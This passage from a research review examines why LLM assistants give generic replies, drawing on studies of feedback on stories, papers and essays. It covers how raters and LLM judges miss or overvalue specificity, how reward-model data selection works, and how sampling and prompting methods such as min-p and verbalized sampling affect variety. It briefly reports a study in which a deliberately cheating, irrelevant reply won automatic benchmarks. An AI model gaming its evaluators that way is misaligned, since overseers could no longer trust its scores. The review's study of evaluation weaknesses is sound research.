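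The judges decided whether each suggestion was specific to the story. The six newer models, from the Gemma, Gemini and GPT families, scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1. Two versions of BLOOMZ, an older open model, scored 0.29 and 0.46. The newer models date from 2024 or earlier, so some assistants could already give specific suggestions by then.

Specific suggestions often missed the main problem. For example, a comment about a character's motives can be specific to the story and still overlook that two events are in the wrong order. GPT-4 scored 0.94 for specificity, but 0.76 for whether its advice would fix the story's biggest fault and 0.59 for whether it would repair the damage the researchers had introduced. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50 on the same measures.

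The specificity scores also leave out most of the praise, because the judges rated only suggestions. All the prompts told the models to write "The text is perfect as-is" if they found no problems, and GPT-3.5 did so in 43% of its feedback. Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, so if a model gave this verdict at random, 25% of the stories it called perfect would be undamaged. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 29%, so its praise hardly depended on whether the story was intact. The figure was 40% for GPT-4 and 52% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some damaged stories may still have read well, but GPT-3.5 could make specific suggestions and still approve stories almost indiscriminately.

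### Reviews of research papers

Scientific reviews show a similar gap between being specific and finding what matters. GPT-4's comments on papers passed Liang and colleagues' shuffle test, since few matched human reviews of other papers. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) later compared several automatic reviewing systems with human reviewers. A language model labelled each strength and weakness by its target, such as the method or the experiments, or as a general comment on the paper.

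Two of the systems, AgentReview and the team's own Multi-Layered Review (MLR), made a smaller share of general comments about strengths than human reviewers did. MLR also made a smaller share about weaknesses, but GPT-5 mini with a simple prompt made about as many as people. The result therefore doesn't show that models in general are more specific than reviewers. The labels also measure specificity only loosely, because a comment like "The experiments are thorough" has a clear target but would fit thousands of papers.

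In a stronger test in the same study, Teo and colleagues checked whether changing a paper changed its review. They used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 conference papers, one at a time, some in main claims and others in minor details. A system counted as catching a contradiction if at least one of its four reviews pointed it out. MLR caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of the best of three older systems.

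One of the older systems, the method from Liang and colleagues' study, missed most contradictions although it had passed the shuffle test. A review can therefore be specific to a paper without responding to a serious error in it. The system cuts long papers short, so some of the errors may have been in text it never received. Its results improved considerably when Teo and colleagues gave it the whole paper and used the same Claude model as MLR, but they made both changes together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone.

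Genuine errors were harder to find. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, MLR raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases and the same problem in 16%. Many of these papers were in mathematics and physics, fields the systems weren't designed for.

### Comments on student essays

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared comments from six models with 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on 448 school essays. LLM judges assessed whether each comment made a relevant and useful point about the writing. Nearly every comment from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed, compared with 88% of the teachers' comments.

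The teachers didn't necessarily read less closely. Tan and colleagues went through the comments the judges had rejected and found terse but legitimate corrections such as "comma after to", friendly remarks to the student, and comments that correctly pointed out a contradiction with an earlier part of the essay. Pointing out a contradiction requires taking more of the essay into account than correcting spelling does, so the relevance check sometimes marked down the more engaged reply.

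The models' comments on the same assignment were also much more alike than the teachers', with an average embedding similarity 27% to 50% higher. Tan and colleagues then replaced quotations and suggested wording with placeholders, so that "Check spelling: 'assitance' should be 'assistance'" became an instruction to change one placeholder to another. The gap widened to between 48% and 59%. The quoted words had made the models' comments look more varied than they were, and the rest of the comment often followed a standard form.

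Direct corrections appeared in 56% of the models' comments and 25% of the teachers'. Comments prompting students to connect ideas, explain why an idea mattered or judge their own writing were rarer from the models. A spelling correction is specific, since it would be useless on an essay that spells the word correctly, but it hardly depends on the student's argument. The substitution test misses this form of repetition because each comment fits its own essay, even though the kind of point raised barely changes from one essay to the next.

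Asking more questions doesn't necessarily mean engaging more with the text. After Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the teachers' comments, 41.5% of the models' comments contained a question, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments in the training data. Many of the models' questions were stock ones, such as "Why is this relevant?" and "Is this necessary?", which could appear beside almost any sentence.

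### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different signs of engagement. The story and peer-review studies mainly tested whether comments depended on the text, while Shaikh and colleagues counted checks on understanding. A model can write detailed comments on a story without ever asking what its author wanted to achieve. Differences between the tasks also explain much of the disagreement. When someone asks for feedback on a text, a reply that ignores the text plainly fails. A Moltbook agent, however, may have had no reason to respond to the post at all, and a person who describes a painful week hasn't said what kind of reply would help.

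Longer replies tend to be more specific, but not always. In the story study, feedback that models wrote as a bulleted list scored 0.92 for specificity, while feedback limited to one sentence scored 0.74. Longer comments on Moltbook were also more specific. A longer reply has more chances to include one specific remark, which may be enough to satisfy a judge even if the rest is padding. But when Rashkin and colleagues asked for a list and named the kinds of problem to look for, the feedback was almost as long as the other lists and scored only 0.84. Short replies can also be specific, as the human supporter's seven-word question about the new position was.

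Model size explains less than it first appears to. The larger BLOOMZ, with 176 billion parameters, scored 0.46 on the stories, while Gemma 2, with nine billion, scored 0.90, and a version of Gemma 2 three times as large scored no higher. Differences in training probably matter more, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference was responsible.

The prompt can make a capable model engage more or less with what it is given. Adding two worked examples to the story prompts lowered specificity from 0.85 to 0.80, partly because the models copied feedback from the examples. On Moltbook, the hidden instructions could account for much of the spam.

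The baker's question is more like the support conversations than a manuscript. It is a short request for an opinion, and it leaves out the costs the answer depends on. An assistant's high score for feedback on stories or papers is therefore weak evidence that it would ask about Monday's wages.

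## Whether evaluators notice generic replies

Developers judge assistants largely by ratings of their replies. If the people and models giving those ratings noticed generic replies and marked them down, such replies should become rarer. The argument that evaluators don't do this has four premises.

1. Evaluators usually see one reply, or one pair of replies, at a time.
2. A generic reply can look good on its own.
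3. The ratings therefore miss how generic it is.
4. Training and model selection then preserve generic replies.

Evaluators who rate one reply at a time can't see repetition across users. It is much less certain that they also miss generic replies, because some reject vague replies and others overvalue concrete detail.

### One reply or one pair at a time

In the usual RLHF procedure, raters compare two replies to a message or score a single reply (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Public rankings collect similar judgements. In one, described in Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), users see two models' replies side by side during a chat and pick the better one.

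Suppose ten raters each see the baker's question about closing on Mondays with a different rewording of "there are many factors to consider". Each gives it four out of five, so the average is 4. If the ten raters had instead seen ten different suggestions, each worth a four, the average would also be 4. The assistant's overall score is

(1/n) Σ s(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where s(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the rating of reply yᵢ to message xᵢ. Each term depends on one message and one reply, so it stays the same however closely the other replies resemble it. Repetition is just as invisible if the baker, the nurse and the florist all receive the same compliments and a different rater scores each reply. Showing raters pairs doesn't help, because both replies in a pair answer the same message.

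Showing a rater only one reply hides repetition, but it only makes generic replies harder to notice, because the rater can still imagine the reply under another message. Judges did this when they rated the specificity of Google's Meena chatbot. People who rate replies all day may also remember seeing the same compliment an hour earlier, but an LLM judge that starts each comparison afresh can't.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for system failures that none of the measurements in use detect. It cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while its output diversity fell 6.5-fold. Some of these failures can't be detected with the available data, but others only require a new measurement. Repetition across users is the second, easier kind to fix, because a company can compare the replies in its own logs.

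### How a generic reply looks on its own

GenericBot showed that an empty reply can seem sensible. Later, in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) replaced human reviews of 300 conference papers with reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstracts alone. GPT-4o graded both sets on qualities such as understanding and coverage, and scored the replacements 0.72 standard deviations higher.

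GPT-4o may give higher scores to another language model's wording, but this probably explains only part of the difference. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 rephrase the human reviews, the scores rose by only 0.19 and 0.10 standard deviations respectively. The replacement reviews may also have been better organised. They weren't fully generic either, since a review based on one paper's abstract wouldn't suit a paper on another topic. The result suggests that a judge can score a reply well even when the reply depends on very little of the material it is supposed to assess.

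*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported a more extreme case, in which giving the same irrelevant reply to every question won on automatic benchmarks. The replies were deliberate attempts to cheat, so this result doesn't show that ordinary vague replies win.

Benchmark designers have since made several changes, though most address other weaknesses. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, had introduced a correction for style shortly before. It models the chance that A beats B as

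σ(a − b + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in headings + ...),

where a and b are the models' strengths and the weights come from users' votes. Further terms cover bold text and lists. A model that wins because its replies are longer therefore gets less credit. Scale later controlled for length, formatting and loading time. None of these corrections would lower the score of the compliments to the baker, which are short and have no headings or lists. A correction for length could even raise it.

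According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), benchmarks for open-ended tasks commonly combine rubric scores from LLM judges with objective questions and some human review. It warns that judges can still mistake fluency for substance. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges by rewriting a reply to break the rubric, which should change the verdict, and by separately altering only the reply's layout, wording or length, which should not.

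A rubric written for the particular message can catch generic replies. The compliments would fail a rubric that requires the reply to ask whether Monday's takings cover wages, but would pass one that requires only a supportive tone and some mention of trade-offs. Judges may also take shortcuts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found signs that a rubric's text can help predict the verdict even without the reply.

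People often reject generic replies when they see a specific alternative beside them, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with vague and concrete answers. This is the main objection to the idea that generic replies look good, but it applies only when one of the replies is specific. If two assistants both send the baker compliments, the rater still has to choose one of them.

### What the ratings miss

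Some ratings may not record a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same reply, in which the assistant answered a user's hello by offering to help. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report. Those 25 included all the inconsistent ratings of generic content.

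That last finding follows partly from the definition, because Ghafouri and colleagues count an unstable rating as a non-attitude only when the content offers no plausible basis for a preference, and a routine greeting hardly offers one. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

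Random ratings would weaken a preference for specific replies but wouldn't reverse it. Suppose 60% of raters have a real opinion, and 70% of those prefer the question about Monday's wages to the compliments. If the other 40% choose at random, the question wins 62% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5). A reward model trained on these choices would score the question 0.49 points higher than the compliments, compared with 0.85 if everyone had a real opinion. Generic replies would win only if the unstable ratings favoured them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters were more permissive when judging harm, but they didn't test whether those raters also favoured generic replies.

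Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of replies to 50 requests from Infinity-Chat, the set of open-ended requests they used in the hivemind study. For each of 750 replies, 25 people gave a score from 1 to 5, and for each of 500 pairs of replies, 25 people chose between the two. The researchers compared these judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. The models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about a reply or when the replies were of similar quality.

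Some of that drop would occur even if the models judged every reply equally well. If a model's score is the reply's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error have the same standard deviation, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Among replies whose quality has half that standard deviation, the same errors lower the correlation to 0.45. Jiang and colleagues got similar results with several ways of choosing the replies, but any selection of similar replies narrows the range of quality. They also didn't record which replies were generic, so the ratings can't show whether models favour them.

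Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, compared six models' evaluations of feedback with those of the people who had received it. These were 321 high-school students in Japan, who had rated 222 pieces of feedback on their answers to biology questions, using a three-point scale for criteria such as clarity. Language models had written 37 pieces for each of six aims, including complete coverage, concrete steps and praise.

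When a model's rating differed from the students' average by at least one point, the model's rating was higher in 372 of 387 cases. Feedback written for complete coverage accounted for 41% of these overratings. Feedback written to praise accounted for 17%, the same as its share of the feedback. The models therefore clearly tended to overrate thorough feedback, but this comparison does not show that they were especially likely to overrate feedback written to praise.

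Thorough feedback on a biology question isn't generic, since it would be useless for a different question. But the students valued the extra information less than the models did. LLM judges also misjudged some teachers' comments on school essays.

### When judges overvalue detail

LLM judges appear to notice how specific a reply is, since they sometimes favour replies for their detail. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) identified a concreteness bias, a tendency to find a reply more credible because it contains figures, technical terms or references to authorities. They looked through cases in which LLM judges had chosen the wrong reply, guessed what had misled the judges, and tested each guess on further examples. They kept the biases that consistently made judges less accurate, and built a collection of 80 test cases covering six of them. In each case, all the researchers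 agreed that the more appealing reply was objectively wrong.

These cases show that concrete detail can mislead judges, but not how often it does, because Park and colleagues chose examples that were likely to cause mistakes. Their other findings suggest that judges don't always prefer the more specific reply. In what they call familiar knowledge bias, a judge prefers a reply containing well-known facts or idioms to one that does exactly what the user asked.

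Judges can also penalise a reply for asking for missing information. A good assistant asks for the text when someone requests a summary but forgets to include it. Park and colleagues found that judges tended to prefer a reply that summarised an imaginary text over one that asked for the real text. The baker's message is more complete, but it leaves out the Monday costs. A judge with this bias could prefer confident advice based on invented costs to a question about the real ones.

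Park and colleagues used a test that comes close to checking whether judges notice which message a reply answers. It pairs a correct reply with a reply to a similar but different instruction, and the wrong reply is often more polished. GPT-4o chose correctly 86.4% of the time, but GPT-3.5 did so 28.8% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Polish evidently misled GPT-3.5, while GPT-4o usually noticed the mismatch. However, a reply to the wrong instruction is easier to fault than a generic one, which doesn't clearly fail to answer either instruction.

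The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. Judges can notice specificity and even overvalue it, but they don't reliably check whether the details are true or relevant to the user's needs.

### How training could preserve generic replies

If raters don't notice how generic a reply is, training could preserve generic replies without rewarding them more than specific ones, because the KL-regularised optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded replies. Suppose the reference model answers a baker with compliments 40% of the time, asks about wages 20% of the time and writes nonsense 40% of the time. Raters reject the nonsense but like the other two replies equally. If training removes nearly all the nonsense, compliments rise to about 67% and the wages question to about 33%, still a ratio of two to one.

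In practice, reward models rarely give two replies exactly the same score. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models often give different scores to replies that people find equally good, and that training then favours one of the replies for no good reason. This could favour either the compliments or the wages question. Whether training preserves generic replies therefore depends on how common they are to begin with and on which replies the reward model's errors favour.

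Selecting training data raises another problem, because developers may keep only the highest-scoring replies from a collection that covers many messages. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that common reward-model benchmarks compare only replies to the same message. Adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the message leaves those comparisons unchanged:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

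If a reward model gives two extra points to every reply to a thank-you note, its benchmark score stays the same. But a developer who uses those scores to keep the top 30% of replies across all messages will keep many more replies to thank-you notes.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training pairs of reward models on HelpSteer ratings. One model in each pair also learned people's average rating of the replies to each message. The table shows the results for the larger of two model sizes, with helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4.

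| Reward model | Correct choices between replies to one message | Helpfulness of the replies it selected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only the differences within each message | 76.1% | baseline |
| Also learned each message's average rating | 75.3% | 0.118 points higher |

The model that did slightly better on the usual kind of test selected worse training data. This shows that a benchmark built from separate comparisons can miss a property that affects training. The experiment measured helpfulness rather than specificity, so it doesn't establish that selecting data this way favours generic replies.

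A judge that misses generic replies may still help train a better assistant. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that having an LLM judge pick the best of several replies, or guide a revision, consistently improved replies. It also found that how well a judge rated replies didn't always match how useful it was in training.

Such gains are harder to interpret when related judges both train and test an assistant, a risk that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also describes. If both judges score compliments highly, training can raise the test score without helping the baker. Using stronger judges or repeating the judgments may not solve this either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that stronger judges were less biased towards longer replies and towards replies in a particular position in the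 pair, but still showed both biases. Asking a judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated.

### Putting the reply under other messages

A judge can apply the substitution test by scoring a reply under other messages as well as its own. If y answers message x, the test measures

r(x, y) − average of r(x′, y) over other messages x′.

The difference should be close to zero for the compliments and large for the question about Monday's wages.

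Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use a similar procedure to examine reward models. They rescore each reply when paired with unrelated messages, one fixed generic instruction, and three paraphrases of the original message. The paraphrases are a useful control because a good score shouldn't depend on the message's exact wording.

Scoring each reply against ten other messages as well as its own takes eleven scores instead of one. The extra scores are cheap to get from a reward model but expensive to get from people. For the single-reply ratings in Infinity-Chat, this test would raise human judgements from 18,750 to 206,250. A developer could save money by testing only a sample of highly rated replies.

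A small drop can also mean that the judge is ignoring the message. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question generally changed the scores of worked solutions less than removing parts of the solution did. That may be reasonable for maths, where a solution often repeats the numbers in the question. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers that judges were supposed to use and found that the judges didn't reliably follow the new ones. A swap test therefore needs some replies known to be specific, because if their scores don't fall either, the fault is in the judge.

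The test also misses flattery that quotes the user's own words, and it would wrongly flag a good reply to "hello" if many of the other messages were greetings too.

### Showing several replies together

Evaluators could also read one assistant's replies to ten different messages. A stock compliment would be obvious because it would recur, while a question about Monday's wages would appear only once. If all ten replies were to the baker's message, a good question about wages could recur too, and would look just as bad as a repeated compliment.

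Jiang and colleagues' hivemind study found repetition only by pooling replies, and it needed 5,000 from each model. Programs can compare that many replies, but raters in Tevet and Berant's pilot studies struggled with more than ten at a time.

Evaluators who read small batches of replies will usually miss a stock reply that appears only occasionally. If an assistant uses the same compliment in 5% of its replies, a random batch of ten will include it at least twice only about 9% of the time. Evaluators who look only for repetition could also miss empty remarks that are worded differently each time.

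### Checking what a reply reveals

Xu and colleagues' Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM) checks whether a review helps to predict what another reviewer wrote about the same paper. If c is the review being tested and h is a human review, then

GEM = log P(h | c) − log P(h).

Before a language model estimates both probabilities, GPT-4o summarises the two reviews in a standard style so that similar phrasing doesn't raise the score. A review that would suit any paper barely helps the model predict what another reviewer wrote, so it should score close to zero.

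As with embedding measures, a reply can still score well just by staying on topic. A second version, GEM-S, reduces this problem by giving the language model a summary of the task, such as the paper's abstract, in both cases. For the baker, the summary could be the original message. Suppose that, given only that message, the model estimates a 4% chance that another adviser would mention wages. The compliments leave the chance at 4%, so they score zero. A question about Monday's costs might raise it to 20%, for a score of log 5, or about 1.6.

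This approach detected the reviews that were based only on abstracts. GPT-4o had scored them higher than the human reviews they replaced, but GEM-S scored them 0.57 standard deviations lower. GPT-4o did better on two other tests. Its scores for about 180 student reviews of project proposals had a rank correlation of 0.54 with an instructor's grades, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S. Its scores also changed more when Xu and colleagues deleted every other sentence from a review. GEM-S therefore works better alongside an LLM judge than as a replacement for one.

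The choice of summary can change whether models or human reviewers score higher. Several large models beat human reviewers when the summary was only the abstract. When Xu and colleagues added the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. Some of the models' advantage probably came from repeating what the authors had already admitted.

The calculation needs fairly little computing power, since models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters ranked the reviewing systems almost identically. Collecting replies from people is the most demanding part. If the comparison replies came from GPT-4o, the method could unfairly rank GPT-4o first. Even with human replies, it favors points that other people also make. If most advisers told the baker that it depends on costs, a reply saying the same would score well, while a useful idea that none of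 them had thought of would add little to a reply's score.

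## Changes to sampling and prompting

Users can't retrain an assistant that gives stock replies, but they can change the prompt and sometimes the settings that control how the software picks each word. Both changes take little effort and can make replies more varied. There is much less research on whether these changes make a reply depend more on the message it answers.

### Choosing the next token

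Temperature changes the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, while two other common methods remove some of the candidates. Nucleus sampling, introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, such as 0.9. Min-p, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, compares each token with the favourite and keeps it only if

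P(token) ≥ p_base × P(most likely token),

where p_base is usually between 0.05 and 0.1. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose an assistant is about to answer the baker who is thinking of closing on Mondays. Its first token could be "There" (to begin "There are many factors to consider"), "Do" (to begin a question about wages) or "Close" (to begin advice to close). Another hundred tokens, which would make no sense here, share the last 1% of the probability. The table shows the effect of doubling the temperature alone, with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and with min-p at 0.1.

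| First token | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2 with nucleus sampling | T = 2 with min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | 70% | 32% | 36% | 53% |
| Do | 21% | 18% | 20% | 29% |
| Close | 8% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| The hundred absurd tokens | 1% | 39% | 32% | 0% |

The higher temperature makes the question about wages slightly less likely, because so much probability goes to absurd tokens. Nucleus sampling still keeps 75 of these tokens, while min-p removes them all. At a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling would remove "Close", because "There" and "Do" already account for 91% of the probability. Neither method adds candidates, so the extra variety in the last column comes from the higher temperature.

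High temperatures can still reduce accuracy with min-p. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on school maths problems at a temperature of 0.7, it solved about 35% with either min-p or nucleus sampling. At 1.5, it solved 18.4% with min-p and under 1% with nucleus sampling.

### When an answer has almost disappeared

These methods struggle when training has pushed the probability of a good answer close to zero. Suppose "Do", which begins a question about wages, has a probability of one in a million, "There" has nearly all the rest, and 50,000 absurd tokens have a probability of one in a billion each. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. "Do" becomes a thousandth as likely as "There", but the absurd tokens together become 1.6 times as likely as "There". The model would then start with nonsense about 1,600 times as often as it would start with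 the question about wages.

Min-p would remove both the nonsense and the question. With p_base at 0.1 and a temperature of T, a token survives only if its original probability was at least 0.1^T of the most likely token's. This threshold is 1% at a temperature of 2 and 0.1% at 3. "Do" would survive only at a temperature of 6 or higher, where any later token with at least a millionth of the most likely token's probability would also survive.

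When Janus raised the temperature for the prompt "Are bugs real?", the model gave the same answer and then gibberish. Yun, An and colleagues also found, in *The Price of Format*, that replies to open-ended prompts stayed similar at high temperatures. They attributed part of this similarity to the chat template, the special tokens that mark who is speaking. Changing the temperature does not remove those tokens.

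### The dispute over min-p

Jiang and colleagues tested whether min-p could reduce the repetition they had found in their hivemind study, using a p_base of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer replies were nearly identical, but 81% of response pairs still exceeded 0.7 similarity and 61.2% exceeded 0.8.

With ordinary sampling, the average similarity between replies to one request exceeded 0.7 in about 92% of cases and 0.8 in 79%. If the two sets of figures are comparable (the paper describes one as pairs and the other as averages), replies became more varied. But the test also doubled the temperature and switched off nucleus sampling, so the change can't be attributed to min-p alone.

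Schaeffer and colleagues object to the conclusion that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". They point out that one sampler's failure isn't evidence about other changes at the time of use, and that the hivemind study tested no changes to training. Another version of the hivemind paper makes the milder claim that decoding methods are an important part of the solution and training is "another crucial component". Its remaining argument is that users shouldn't have to configure a sampler themselves.

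Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that min-p may not raise diversity at all. They rely on an earlier paper, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), which reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's developers. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. In the setting meant to produce high diversity, min-p did significantly better in five of 12 comparisons, but after correction for multiple comparisons only one remained significant, and it concerned quality, not diversity. In a second study by the developers, min-p led only in settings where its own scores were lower than in other settings.

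With 53 raters, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the reanalysis is consistent with how min-p works, since min-p only removes candidate tokens. This may make higher temperatures usable, but that helps only if the resulting text is better than text sampled at a normal temperature, and the ratings don't show that it is.

### Asking for something less obvious

Schaeffer and colleagues varied the prompt to show that a change at the time of use can work. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each, using the request "Write a metaphor about" the topic and five alternatives. One alternative added the word "creative", another called for originality and no clichés, and a third suggested drawing on an unexpected domain. The "poet" prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The last included an instruction to consider what most language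 models would write and then do something else.

All five alternatives to the plain request usually increased diversity, each scoring higher than it on 80% to 92% of 108 combinations of topic, measure and scale. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of a single model's replies from 17.4 to 28.9. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the replies' embeddings cover. Length doesn't explain the gain, because this prompt produced the shortest replies.

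The evidence that the prompts produced new ideas is weaker. A language model labelled the main idea in each reply, and the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The labelling model also couldn't classify 39% to 45% of replies under these prompts, up from 20%. Some of those may have been original and others merely obscure, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality.

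### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for several answers at once, which they call verbalized sampling. It works in three steps.

1. The user asks for, say, five replies, each with a probability. The prompt can also require every probability to be below 0.10, which pushes the model towards unusual answers.
2. The model writes all five replies and their probabilities in one output. In an example in Zhang and colleagues, five coffee jokes came with probabilities of 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07.
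3. If only one reply is needed, a program picks it at random in proportion to those numbers. They add up to 0.62, so the first joke has a 29% chance (0.18/0.62) and the last an 11% chance.

For poems, stories and jokes, the team skipped the third step, the draw, and kept every candidate. They needed the draw for simulated conversations because one reply has to be chosen before the other speaker can continue.

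The premise is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. When someone asks for one coffee joke, it tells the one about the mugging. A typical list of five jokes doesn't repeat the same joke, so asking for a list brings out others. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities goes further, because the most typical response should then approximate the range of answers the model learned before post-training. This method changes the request, so a rare joke is still almost impossible as an answer to the original one.

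They tested this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities came close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. Advice is harder to check because no one can count how often every possible answer to the baker appears. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the checks on these probabilities covered closed sets, such as states and programming languages, and that models' stated confidence is often too high.

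Other studies also suggest that models describe a range of answers better than they reproduce it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) includes nine tasks in which a model must match the spread of people's responses. Most general-purpose models came closer when asked to describe the whole distribution than when sampled repeatedly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using the same kind of query as verbalized sampling.

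### Gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one piece at a time. People who rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed the difference.

| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
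| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list accounted for 93% of the improvement. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories, where the list alone did little.

The effect on quality depended heavily on the model. In this table for poems, each cell gives diversity as a percentage, then a quality score out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigned the quality scores, including those for its own poems in one row.

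| Model | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 / 68.6 | 10.6 / 65.6 | 15.2 / 63.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8 / 60.6 | 17.2 / 61.4 | 17.0 / 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 / 65.6 | 22.2 / 66.4 | 28.2 / 65.0 |
| o3 | 13.2 / 77.0 | 26.8 / 76.9 | 26.0 / 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 / 48.7 | 24.2 / 41.5 | 28.0 / 41.5 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama lost five to seven points of quality, while Gemini and o3 roughly doubled their diversity with almost no loss of quality. For Claude and o3, the plain list was just as diverse. Asking for the candidates over several turns often avoided the loss of quality. With GPT-4.1, the multi-turn version scored 16.2 for diversity and 69.6 for quality. Asking for too many candidates at once also lowered quality.

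Later work confirms the gain over single requests more clearly than the value of the probabilities. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used the several-turn version to generate test cases for AI agents. Without it, the wording became more repetitive (self-BLEU rose by 0.14 on average). The most capable models benefited most from the method. But the comparison was with separate single requests, so asking for a plain list without probabilities might have worked as well.

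Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that asking a model for as many valid answers as possible in one prompt gave a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time. This doesn't show whether adding probabilities helps further. They also found that the most useful model varied by request. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a share of the highest possible total. On requests from real chats, the best single model scored 23.8%, while picking the best model for each request in hindsight would have scored 33.0%. A program trained to choose the model in advance scored 26.3%.

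### More varied or more specific

Temperature, nucleus sampling and min-p all select tokens using their probability given the current message. Unlike the mutual-information score used for early chatbots, they don't account for how likely the reply would be after a different message. They can therefore replace one compliment to a baker with another compliment as easily as with a more specific reply, such as a question about wages.

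Prompts that ask for variety have the same limitation. "Avoid clichés" might remove "Great question!" but leave an unusual compliment that would suit the nurse just as well. Verbalized sampling could return five vague replies with five probabilities. The studies of it above measured how much the replies differed from each other, but did not test whether the same replies would also fit other messages.

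Simulated conversations come closest to such a test. Zhang and colleagues had models play people whom a fundraiser asked to donate to Save the Children. With ordinary prompting, one simulated donor gave a dollar and then exchanged pleasantries that could have ended almost any conversation. With verbalized sampling, another offered ten cents and then withdrew the offer because grocery money was tight. Verbalized sampling also brought the amounts donated closer to those of real people. But under both methods, each model had a description of the person it was playing, and the team measured the variety and readability of the language, not whether each reply depended on what the fundraiser had just written.

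Varied replies can still give a user a specific one if someone chooses among them. If one reply in ten includes a question about wages, a baker who sees five independent replies has a 41% chance of seeing that question. If only one in a thousand does, the chance is 0.5%. A program could also choose, but it would need a measure of specificity, since picking the most probable reply could bring back the compliments.

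The two aims can conflict. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave a model the profiles of survey respondents and asked for each person's answer. According to its full title, changes that raise agreement with individuals can worsen the fit to the overall distribution. Suppose 70% of people with some profile agree with a statement. A model that always predicts agreement is right for 70% of them but shows no variety. A model that randomly answers "agree" 70% of the time matches the overall split but is right for only 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²).

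### Adding context and asking for a particular point

More context gives the model something specific to use. The baker could add Monday's costs and the share of Monday's sales that would move to Tuesday. With the costs in the earlier example, closing increases profit if half the sales move but not if only a quarter do. The baker can test whether the model uses the figures by sending one version of the message with each share, since the advice should then change.

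Adding context to a prompt can make replies worse. A short user profile increased inappropriate agreement in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, and worked examples made feedback on stories slightly less specific in a study by Rashkin and colleagues.

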